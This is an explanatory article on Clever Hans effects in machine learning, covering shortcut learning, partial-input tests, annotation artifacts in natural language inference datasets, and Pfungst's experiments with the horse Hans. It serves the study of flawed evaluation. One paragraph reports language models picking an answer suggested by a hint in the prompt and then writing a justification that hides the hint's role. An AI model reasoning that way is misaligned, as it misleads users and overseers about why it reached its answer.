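# Clever Hans effects in machine learning: text classifiers that succeed on part of the input

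## Shortcuts and partial inputs: the terms and the basic test

A machine-learning system can give right answers for reasons that have little to do with its task. A Clever Hans effect occurs when people take such answers as proof of the ability the task was meant to test. The name comes from a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to small, unintended cues from its questioner. In software that sorts texts into categories, a clear sign of the effect is that the answers stay correct after someone deletes a part of the text that is necessary for the task. For example, a program meant to judge whether one sentence contradicts another may do well when it receives only the second sentence.

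### Classifiers, training and held-out tests

A text classifier gives a text, or a group of texts, one label from a fixed set. A spam filter chooses between "spam" and "not spam", and a sentiment classifier decides whether a review is positive or negative. Choosing one of four answers to an exam question is also classification, with the answers as the labels. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes three ways to build a classifier. People can write its rules by hand, ask a large language model for a label, or train a classifier on examples with correct labels. Training on labelled examples is the most common.

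Training starts from m examples, each a text x with its correct label y. The classifier f turns a text into a probability for every label, and a loss function ℓ turns the probability of the correct label into a penalty. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function, the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It comes to about 0.11 if the classifier gave the correct label 90%, 0.69 at 50% and 2.30 at 10%. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to make the average penalty as small as it can:

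L(f) = (1/m) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₘ), yₘ)]

The formula does not account for how the classifier reaches its answer. If an incidental feature correlates with a label and is easier to learn than the intended one, training will tend to favour it, as Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*.

A small training loss may only mean that the classifier has memorised its examples, so developers hold some examples back. They usually collect one dataset, split it at random into a training set and a test set, and report accuracy, the percentage of right answers, on the test set. This is an in-distribution test because the same process produced both sets, although the test examples are new to the classifier. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, points out that any correlation in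 the training set will also hold, approximately, in the test set, so a classifier that has learned it will score well. An out-of-distribution test uses data gathered in a different way, where the old correlation may be weaker, absent or reversed.

### Cues, shortcuts and artifacts

The intended signal is the information that the task's designers meant the classifier to use. A cue is any feature of the input that helps predict the label in a given dataset. Some cues are legitimate. The word "amazing" in a review is good evidence of a positive opinion, although, as Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) note in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, it misleads under negation or sarcasm. A shortcut is any rule, based on a cue, that works on the dataset but fails when the cue no longer predicts the label.

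The idea of a shortcut, a decision rule that passes the benchmark but fails elsewhere, comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which argued that many separately reported failures were symptoms of one problem. The paper sorts decision rules by the data they work on. Most conceivable rules do not fit the training examples. Others fit them but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts work on both but fail on data from a different source, where the intended solution still works.

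Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate a shortcut with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network trained on them classified new pictures of the same kind very well. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the location of the object and ignored the shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. Because shape, size and location all gave the right answer there, nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended feature, and testing on more pictures from the same source could not have shown which feature the network used.

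The same trick works on strings of characters. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example in which the training set is every string of zeros and ones up to four characters long. The intended rule accepts a string if it is a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. Only 01 and 0011 qualify in the training set, so a rule that accepts just those two strings is right on all of it but wrongly rejects 000111.

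A dataset artifact is a link between a cue and a label that comes from how people collected or wrote the data. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used the term "annotation artifacts" for the patterns left by paid writers who compose examples to order. They stress that an artifact makes no single example wrong. Every label may be correct, but the cue appears more often with one label than with others. Proofreading therefore does not help much. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, point out that people check examples one by one, while artifacts are visible only across the whole dataset, where a learning algorithm looks for patterns.

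Much of the literature uses the term "spurious correlations" instead. In statistics, these are correlations without a causal link, due to chance or a third factor. Machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded 65 papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, would not generalise, would not be used by a person, or was socially harmful. Schwartz and Stanovsky found three definitions in language research alone, the broadest of which covers every correlation between a single word and a label. Almost any word correlates with the label to some degree, and Eisenstein (2022) concludes in *Informativeness and Invariance* that identifying the harmful correlations requires domain knowledge.

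*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) divides the terms more neatly, placing the spurious correlation in the data and the shortcut in the model that relies on it. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. For example, water birds really do appear on water more often than land birds, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the water-bird pictures is an accident of how the pictures were collected. Dataset artifacts are of this second kind, though a shortcut can rely on either.

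The term "Clever Hans" comes from psychology. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that had an excellent test score but recognised many horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The 2024 survey treats Clever Hans behaviour as another name for a shortcut, but an earlier paper, *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing* (2017), uses the term for a mistake by observers, who "wrongly and prematurely attribute" human-like reasoning to a model. The older usage is more exact, because people who know about a shortcut are not misled by it. A Clever Hans effect requires both a model that gets right answers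 from a shortcut and an observer who mistakes those answers for evidence of the intended ability.

### The partial-input test

Many text tasks have an input in several parts, such as two sentences, a claim with its evidence, or a question with its options. Call the full input A plus B, where A is a part that the task supposedly cannot do without. If the label really depends on A and B together, B alone should be of little use. For a trained classifier, Feng and colleagues lay out the first four of these steps, and the fifth is the comparison that gives the score its meaning:

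1. Split the input into A and B, and choose B as the part to keep.
2. Delete A from every example in the training set and the test set, leaving the labels alone.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance, with the majority baseline, and with the score of a classifier that had the full input.

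Chance accuracy is one divided by the number of labels. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common label, and it can be much higher than chance. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets of sentence pairs. In one dataset, where the two sentences differ by an adjective, a classifier given only the second sentence was right 85.27% of the time. This equaled the majority baseline, so the classifier did no better than always giving the most common label. Comparing its accuracy only with chance, which is 50% for two labels, would have made the dataset look badly flawed. The best system given both sentences reached 92.2%.

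The full-input score is the upper end of the scale. Suppose the majority baseline is 50%, the partial-input score 80% and the full-input score 90%. Then B alone is enough to gain 30 of the 40 points between the baseline and the full-input score. But the full-input classifier may not get those 30 points from B. As Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, a high partial-input score shows only that a classifier could ignore A. A low partial-input score does not rule out artifacts that involve both parts.

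Large language models have made a second version of the test common, one that requires no training. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave existing models the four options of a multiple-choice item without the question and asked for the letter of the correct option. Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples, also without their questions.

The two versions of the test yield similar-looking percentages that mean different things. A classifier trained on thousands of reduced examples can learn patterns specific to that dataset, so its success is evidence about the dataset. A prompted model has seen only a handful of reduced examples, so it must rely mostly on what it learned earlier, which may include general knowledge, how correct answers are usually worded, or the test items themselves. It may also infer the missing part of the input. Balepur, Desai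 and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found models making such inferences in their written reasoning, and they dispute that success on part of the input is always a flaw.

Failure is also harder to interpret, because it may only reflect an unusual prompt. In the 2024 experiments, some models named an option that did not exist. Balepur and colleagues scored each such reply as a random guess, worth a quarter of a point, to avoid penalizing the models for the format.

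Prompting makes it possible to check individual items for shortcuts. The toolkit *BenchMarker* (2026) gives three strong language models the answer options of each multiple-choice question without the question text, and flags a shortcut if at least two answer correctly. Some false alarms are unavoidable, because if all three guessed independently at random among four options, at least two would be right about 16% of the time.

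### An invented example

A hypothetical dataset contains 1,000 sentence pairs, half labeled "contradiction" and half "no contradiction". The people who wrote the contradictions often put "never" in the second sentence. The word appears there in half of all the pairs, and 80% of those pairs are contradictions.

| Second sentence | Contradiction | No contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| with "never" | 400 | 100 | 500 |
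| without "never" | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Poliak and colleagues measure how far a word gives a label away by dividing the number of examples that have both by the number that have the word, here 400/500 = 0.8. Now take the rule "answer 'contradiction' if the second sentence has 'never', otherwise toss a coin". Its expected accuracy is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

or 65%, against 50% for both chance and the majority baseline, and the rule makes no use of the first sentence.

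A trained classifier would do better than the 65% achieved using only the presence of "never". Because the labels are equally common, the absence of the word is as strong evidence for "no contradiction" as its presence is for contradiction. A classifier that uses both presence and absence gets 800 of the 1,000 pairs right.

Suppose next that the developers set aside 200 pairs at random as a test set. About 100 of them will contain "never", and about 80 of those will be contradictions, so the coin-tossing rule scores roughly 65% again. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a pure guesser's score on 200 pairs has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and 65% is more than four standard deviations above chance. A larger test set from the same collection would only give a more precise estimate of the rule's accuracy.

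Two classifiers that both receive the full input can score about 80% on the test set for different reasons. One looks only at whether "never" is present. The other compares the sentences but gets one pair in five wrong, whatever the wording. On new pairs in which "never" is equally common under both labels, the first drops to 50% and the second stays at 80%. If "never" instead appeared mainly in pairs that do not contradict, with the table's proportions reversed, the first would drop to 20%.

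The old test set can distinguish the two classifiers if its pairs are divided by whether "never" points to the correct label. The word-based classifier is always right on the roughly 160 pairs where it does and always wrong on the remaining 40, while the other classifier scores around 80% in both groups. But someone has to suspect "never" before dividing the pairs this way, and an overall score of 80% gives no reason to. The partial-input test doesn't require suspecting a particular word. A researcher deletes the first sentence of each pair and trains a classifier on the second. An accuracy near 80%, where the designers expected 50%, shows that the second sentences contain clues to the labels, even if nobody yet knows which word is responsible.

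## The horse Clever Hans and the experiments that explained him

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, who taught him for four years much as one teaches a schoolchild. Von Osten showed the horse to visitors for free in a courtyard around noon each day. Oskar Pfungst's book *Clever Hans* (1911) describes how Hans tapped out most answers with his right forefoot and gave others by moving his head or fetching an object. When someone asked him for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He also seemed to read German, tell the time, name musical notes and know the calendar. He received bread or carrots for correct answers.

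Hans could solve problems that von Osten had never practised with him, and von Osten took this as proof that the horse understood numbers. Hans also answered other people when von Osten was away. Schillings, a zoologist who arrived as a sceptic in July 1904, soon got correct answers on his own, which made a trick by von Osten seem unlikely. But these successes were much like good scores on an in-distribution test, because although the problems and questioners were new, every questioner still knew the answer and stood where Hans could see him.

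On 12 September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, reported that they had found no trickery. Some had watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands separately, while the circus manager watched his overall behaviour. They had set out only to determine whether anyone was helping Hans on purpose, but they also ruled out unintentional signs of any familiar kind and recommended further research. Many people still took the report to mean that Hans could think, as Stumpf complained in his introduction to the book.

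### Questioners who did not know the answer

Stumpf began a longer investigation in October with two colleagues. Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, ran the experiments, mostly in a tent in the courtyard. He first tested whether Hans could answer when nobody present knew the solution.

In one test, Pfungst held up cards with numerals so that only the horse could see them. Hans tapped the correct number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner had seen the card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. In an addition test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. The men then repeated each sum after telling each other their numbers, and Hans got 29 of 31 right.

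Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that unfamiliar conditions would not confuse the horse. He was also careful about the few successes, because Hans had a habit of tapping 3. That number made up a sixth of the horse's wrong answers to Pfungst, so a correct 3 was weak evidence. Comparing a classifier with the majority baseline similarly guards against mistaking a habitual answer for ability.

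In a calendar test, Hans gave four right answers out of 14, although the questioner did not know which weekdays the dates fell on. The horse's keeper was standing nearby and knew those four answers. When Pfungst asked about more distant dates, which the keeper could not work out, Hans failed. Pfungst concluded that nobody present, including the questioner, should know the answer.

These trials showed that Hans depended on people, but not how the answer reached him. Von Osten believed that the horse could hear a question even if someone only thought it. When Pfungst waited until Hans had started tapping and only then thought of the number 5, Hans still tapped five times. As in a partial-input test, the answer was right even though the problem was missing. Hans therefore had to be getting his information while he tapped.

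### Large and small blinders

To test whether Hans needed to see the questioner, Pfungst fitted him with blinders 15 centimetres square. The questioner stood to one side, where Hans could hear him but not see him, and then stepped into view and repeated the problem. Hans strained so hard to see the questioner that Pfungst could not always tell whether the horse had succeeded, and Pfungst recorded those trials as "undecided". An earlier series with smaller blinders had produced many more undecided trials.

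| Did Hans see the questioner? | Large blinders: trials | Correct | Small blinders: trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 35 | 6% | 25 | 24% |
| Undecided | 11 | 18% | 39 | 72% |
| Yes | 56 | 89% | 44 | 82% |

With the large blinders on, Hans answered well when he saw the questioner and failed when he did not. Discomfort could not explain the failures, since he wore the same blinders in both sets of trials.

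Von Osten doubted that the horse would tolerate blinders, and he agreed to the small pair only after other ways of blocking the view had given unclear results. He had cut the straps because he thought they bothered the horse, so the blinders stuck out at an angle and covered only the rear part of Hans's field of vision. Hans could probably peer over the edge, which would explain why he did almost as well in the undecided trials as when he clearly saw the questioner. Von Osten counted the undecided trials as ones in which Hans had seen nothing. By that count, Hans was right in about 34 of 64 trials (53%) "without seeing", which made it seem that he could manage without visual signals. The same mistake with the large blinders would have raised his score only from 6% to about 9%.

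In December 1904, a few days after Stumpf had published the explanation, a Berlin newspaper reported that Hans still answered correctly in blinders. Pfungst suspected that this was again because the blinders were too small. In any experiment that removes information, a good score does not show that the subject can do without that information if some of it still gets through.

### The signal and how Pfungst tested it

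Pfungst discovered the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Schillings and Pfungst made the same movements, and Pfungst had been getting correct answers from Hans before he knew why.

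In later laboratory tests, Pfungst took the horse's place and tapped with his hand while people concentrated on a number. Of 25 people, 23 made the same kind of involuntary movement, usually of less than a millimetre. Pfungst reports that a questioner could turn his back on the horse and still get the right answer, because the signal came from the movement of the head. Some modern accounts, including *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, say instead that Hans read facial expressions.

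If the jerk was the signal, it had to come before Hans stopped tapping. Two observers checked this with stopwatches, one watching the questioner and the other the horse. For Schillings and Pfungst, the jerk came first in most measurements. For von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, it came first more than half the time in only three of six series. Pfungst attributed this to the difficulty of seeing the movement, but the timings alone were not conclusive.

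Pfungst confirmed this explanation by giving the signals on purpose. When he lowered his head slightly, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 trials, whether or not he had asked a question. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but did not move until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. In all, 26 trials of this kind gave similar results. Pfungst describes these trials in the second chapter of his book, though some critics have said that he never managed to make Hans answer wrongly by giving the signals deliberately.

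The signal and the correct number had always coincided, so Hans could have been following either. When Pfungst separated them, Hans followed the signal. Counterfactual edits test text classifiers in the same way.

Hans's mistakes also fitted this explanation. When he had to fetch a cloth of a certain colour from a row, von Osten unknowingly turned toward the right one, and Hans walked in that direction. Of his 63 wrong choices, 73% were cloths next to the correct one. Pfungst found no pattern in the colours that Hans supposedly confused.

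Stumpf thought that Hans had learned to watch his master's posture over years of practice because it brought him food. Von Osten rewarded the right number of taps, whether Hans had counted or watched. Likewise, a loss function gives the same value however a model arrives at its output. Stumpf also regretted that von Osten had never asked a question whose answer he hadn't taught Hans, such as the cube root of 729. A correct answer would have suggested that Hans wasn't working out the answers himself.

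Von Osten was furious with Hans for failing the first blinder tests, but by the next day he believed in the horse as firmly as ever. He later forbade further experiments and went on exhibiting Hans.

### How the name came into machine learning

Researchers who study music software were using the comparison to Clever Hans by 2014. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) uses the word "horse" for any system that appears to solve a problem without solving it. He argues that researchers in his field often cannot tell such systems from real solutions, because they accept agreement with a dataset's labels as evidence of musical knowledge.

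The software library CleverHans is also named after the horse. It is used to test models against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes the library. Goodfellow, a co-author of the report, explained in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the name was chosen because adversarial examples show that algorithms often get the right answer for the wrong reason.

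Later papers often credit the term to Lapuschkin and colleagues, who found that an image classifier recognised many horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. They compared two classifiers that scored very well on the same 9,963 pictures. For each decision, they computed a heatmap, which marks how much each part of the picture contributed. The heatmap for a deep neural network highlighted the horse and its rider, while the heatmap for an older type of classifier highlighted the tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's confidence fell sharply and the network's hardly changed. Like Pfungst, they found a possible cue by observation and then confirmed it by intervention.

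The neural network also used a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes partly by the padding that the researchers had added to make the pictures square. This padding was usually plain blue in aeroplane pictures. The researchers missed the shortcut when they looked through the heatmaps by eye, and noticed it only after a program sorted the heatmaps into groups. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, repeated the horse experiment with a system that detects unusual images. This system also reacted to the tags, as well as to bars and fences, which are common in pictures of show jumping.

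In 2019 the language researcher Benjamin Heinzerling applied the name to text tasks in *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. He was responding to the finding that a language model could often pick the right step in an argument without seeing the argument's claim or reason. He proposed that researchers assume a high-scoring model has learned nothing useful until someone shows otherwise. He also proposed that they deliberately damage each dataset to see whether scores fall. They could delete part of the input, shuffle the words, assign some labels at random, or replace nouns and verbs with unrelated ones. If a model still does well, either the dataset contains cues or the task does not need what the researchers removed.

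Heinzerling also wanted new datasets to go through a trial period, during which researchers would claim only that a model does well on the dataset, not that it can do the task.

In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a model on only the silent parts of recordings from a widely used collection. It distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with 98.9% accuracy, slightly better than the 97.2% for the original recordings. After the researchers reduced background noise and evened out the volume, accuracy on the silent parts fell to 63.1%. The model had evidently been using differences in how the two groups were recorded.

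In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) examined five more clinical collections and got mixed results. With one set of audio features, classifiers given only silence scored 0.90 out of 1 on a collection for the speech disorder dysarthria, against 0.87 for full recordings. On a collection for Parkinson's disease, they scored 0.46 with silence and 0.74 with full recordings. The dysarthria collection has only 15 speakers, about three of them in the test set, so the small difference there means little.

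### Where the comparison fails

Hans got his cue from a questioner who knew the answer and reacted to each tap, so he could only guess when the questioner didn't know it. A text classifier gets its cues from the dataset, so hiding the labels from the person running the test would have no effect on the classifier.

The cues also differ in how much information they carry. Hans's questioner did the whole calculation and passed on the exact result, so the horse was nearly always right with the cue and nearly always wrong without it. A word in a text usually only makes one label more likely than another. A classifier may combine several such words with some of the intended signal, so its accuracy may fall only partway when the cues are removed.

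Language models sometimes behave more like Hans. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) discusses prompts that include a hint such as "A famous professor thinks the solution is option C". Models tend to choose the suggested option whether or not it is correct, then write a justification for it. As with Hans, the questioner supplies the answer, but here in plain words.

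The presence of a cue in the data also does not fully explain why a model uses it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn without task labels, and attributed the effect more to the learning method than to the data. When comparing pictures of garbage trucks, the model CLIP relied on a logo in the corner, while two other models relied on the truck itself. CLIP learns by matching pictures with text, so writing in a picture is especially useful to it. When the researchers put the logo on every picture, a classifier built on CLIP dropped from 85.0% to 80.5% accuracy in recognising types of truck.

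## Natural language inference: guessing the label from the second sentence

In 2017, two research groups showed that a program could often pick the right ending for a short story without reading the story. A year later, other researchers found the same weakness in natural language inference, a much more popular task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In both cases, paid writers had composed sentences to fit each answer, and they worded them differently depending on the answer.

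### Choosing a story's ending without the story

The story cloze task gives a model the first four sentences of a story and two endings, one of which fits the story. In one story, John acts silly to impress a girl at work, and she tells him to grow up. In the right ending she gives him a second chance, and in the wrong one he is happy that she rejected him. The task's creators had tried to rule out easy solutions by having the same person write both endings of a story and requiring each ending to be sensible when read alone. Nine simple methods had scored close to chance.

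Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple classifier on the endings alone. It used only the length of the ending, short sequences of words and strings of four characters. It labelled 64.5% of individual endings correctly, against 50% for chance. In the task, exactly one of the two endings is right, so when the classifier gave both the same label, the researchers reversed the less confident one. With this rule, it chose the right ending 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points short of the best system at the time. Cai and colleagues reached 72.5% with another system that used only the endings. A language model that Schwartz and colleagues trained on whole stories reached 67.7%.

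The differences in style were small. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. Wrong endings more often began with a name and used negative words such as "hates", while right endings had more adjectives. A reader would not notice these differences in a single pair, but the classifier could add them up over thousands of endings.

Schwartz and colleagues also tried their classifier on COPA, an older test of common sense whose writers were told to be brief and to avoid names and slang. The classifier scored 53.2%, close to chance. Better instructions may therefore help writers avoid leaving cues, although this classifier was trained on story endings and would miss any cues found only in COPA.

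### Three hypotheses for every premise

In natural language inference, a model judges one sentence, the hypothesis, given that another, the premise, is true. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if the premise leaves the matter open. Poliak and colleagues quote the view that solving the task perfectly would require human-level understanding of language.

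*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), built from captions of Flickr photos. Workers saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced most of the corpus's 570,152 pairs, which are split almost equally among the three labels. Other workers relabelled about a tenth of the pairs, and at least three of five people agreed on the label for 98% of these.

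Bowman and colleagues chose captions so that both sentences would describe the same scene. Without a shared scene, "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" could describe two different boats, and it would be unclear whether they conflict. But this choice also made contradictions easy to write, since "The man is sleeping" contradicts almost any caption that describes a man doing something.

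*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a set of 433,000 pairs collected with the same method. Its premises come from ten kinds of text, including fiction, telephone conversations and travel guides, but only five of the ten appear in the training set. The "matched" test set uses those five, and the "mismatched" test set uses the other five to test models on unfamiliar kinds of text. In both test sets, however, workers wrote the hypotheses by following the same kind of instructions.

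Gururangan and colleagues give an example from SNLI with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock" for entailment, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" for neutral, and "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" for contradiction. All three labels are correct, but each hypothesis also contains a clue to its label. The entailment has a vague number, the neutral hypothesis has an invented motive, and the contradiction has the word "not".

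### A classifier that never saw the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained the text classifier fastText on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises, to measure how much such hints revealed about the labels. The classifier treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it captures little of the grammar.

| Test set | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
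|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 52.3% | 35.2% |

Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results. The mismatched MultiNLI texts were of kinds absent from the classifier's training data, so the small gap between the two MultiNLI scores suggests that most of the cues came from how people wrote hypotheses rather than from the subject matter.

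The researchers then looked for the words responsible, using pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

A PMI of zero means the word carries no information about that label. In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, half the hypotheses contain "never", half the pairs are contradictions, and 40% of the pairs are contradictions whose hypothesis contains "never". The PMI is therefore log(0.4 / 0.25), or about 0.47 with natural logarithms.

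Raw PMI exaggerates the link between rare words and labels. With three equally common labels, a word that appears five times, always in contradictions, gets the highest possible score of 1.10. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count to prevent this. The rare word's counts become 105, 100 and 100, and its PMI drops to about 0.03, while a word that occurs thousands of times keeps most of its score.

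| Label | Typical cue words | Likely habit of the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, least | replacing a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite, because | adding a detail or reason that the premise does not give |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping, cat | denying the premise or describing something incompatible |

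"Cat" is probably on the list because so many of the photos show dogs. No single word accounts for much of the classifier's success, so it had to combine many weak cues. None of the five words that most strongly indicated contradiction in each dataset appeared in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions or 7.6% of MultiNLI's.

Hypothesis length was another cue. In SNLI the median neutral hypothesis had 9 words, since adding a detail makes a sentence longer, whereas 60% of the entailed ones had 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer were entailed. Among entailed hypotheses, 8.8% used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, so some workers apparently wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect this kind of overlap between the sentences. A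 later test set called HANS examines it.

### The example in the instructions

The workers' instructions may have introduced some of these cues. The instructions contained one worked example, with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The suggested true caption was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the false one "The pets are sitting on a couch."

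"Animal" and "outdoors" are among SNLI's five strongest cues for entailment. The example also leaves out the number of dogs, and many workers left out numbers too. Its neutral caption adds a purpose, like the bamboo seller's wish to provide for her family. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the example primed the workers. They did not test this by giving other workers a different example, and people might well have turned dogs into animals without seeing the example.

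Another explanation is that workers wrote the contradictions that came most easily. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the phrases "nobody is" and "nobody has" occurred only in contradictions, probably because negating a premise takes so little thought. Poliak and colleagues make a similar point about sleeping, which contradicts nearly any activity shown in a photo. The instructions gave workers no reason to look for a subtler contradiction.

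### Easy and Hard examples

A hypothesis-only score shows that cues exist, but not whether models given both sentences use them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. They called a pair Easy if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and called the rest Hard. They trained three leading inference models on the ordinary training sets, with both sentences, and scored them on the Easy and Hard pairs separately.

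| Model | SNLI: full | Easy | Hard | MultiNLI matched: full | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

On SNLI, the best model, DIIN, had an accuracy of 93.4% on Easy pairs and 72.7% on Hard ones. Hard pairs made up a third of the test set but accounted for about two-thirds of DIIN's mistakes. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models relied heavily on artifacts and were worse at recognising entailment than people had thought.

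The first conclusion is stronger than the table supports. FastText scores zero on the Hard pairs by definition, so a model that used exactly the same cues would also score zero. DIIN scored 72.7% on them, so it had other information, most plausibly from the premise. Easy pairs may also be simpler for reasons unrelated to those cues, and later critics have disputed how much a hypothesis-only result can reveal about a model that sees both sentences. The second conclusion is safer, since an average over mostly Easy pairs hides a much weaker score on the Hard ones.

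Deleting a dataset's Easy pairs can fail to repair it. In the invented dataset, deleting every pair in which the presence or absence of "never" points to the right label removes 800 of the 1,000 pairs. The remaining 200 are contradictions exactly when the hypothesis lacks "never", so the word now predicts the label perfectly, but in the opposite direction.

Gururangan and colleagues warn of the same problem with "no" in the real data. They add that deleting Easy pairs would remove useful information, such as the fact that a dog is an animal, and they prefer to balance the cues across labels. Other researchers use a hypothesis-only model during training to steer a full model away from the cues, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

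### Ten datasets compared

Poliak and colleagues ran the hypothesis-only test on a wider range of data, covering ten datasets. Only SNLI and MultiNLI had hypotheses that people wrote on request. The other eight used sentences that researchers had paired, edited, generated or converted from datasets for other tasks.

| Dataset | Pairs | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
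| MultiNLI (matched development set) | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The classifier beat the majority baseline on six datasets and matched it on four. Relative to the baseline, the gains were largest on the two datasets for which people were asked to write hypotheses, at 101% for SNLI and 57% for MultiNLI, compared with 32% for SPR. This fits the idea that the writing task is an important source of cues, although SPR gained slightly more than MultiNLI in percentage points. But the four datasets with no gain are the four smallest. A neural network may need more than 10,000 examples to pick up weak cues, so these results are poor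 evidence that the small datasets lack them. There is contrary evidence for SICK, since Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and word overlap were highly predictive of its labels.

In FN+, the cue was bad grammar. The dataset was built by replacing single words in sentences with supposed paraphrases, and poor replacements produced hypotheses such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues read a sample of 100 hypotheses that the classifier had labelled correctly. Of the 50 labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of the 50 labelled as not entailed.

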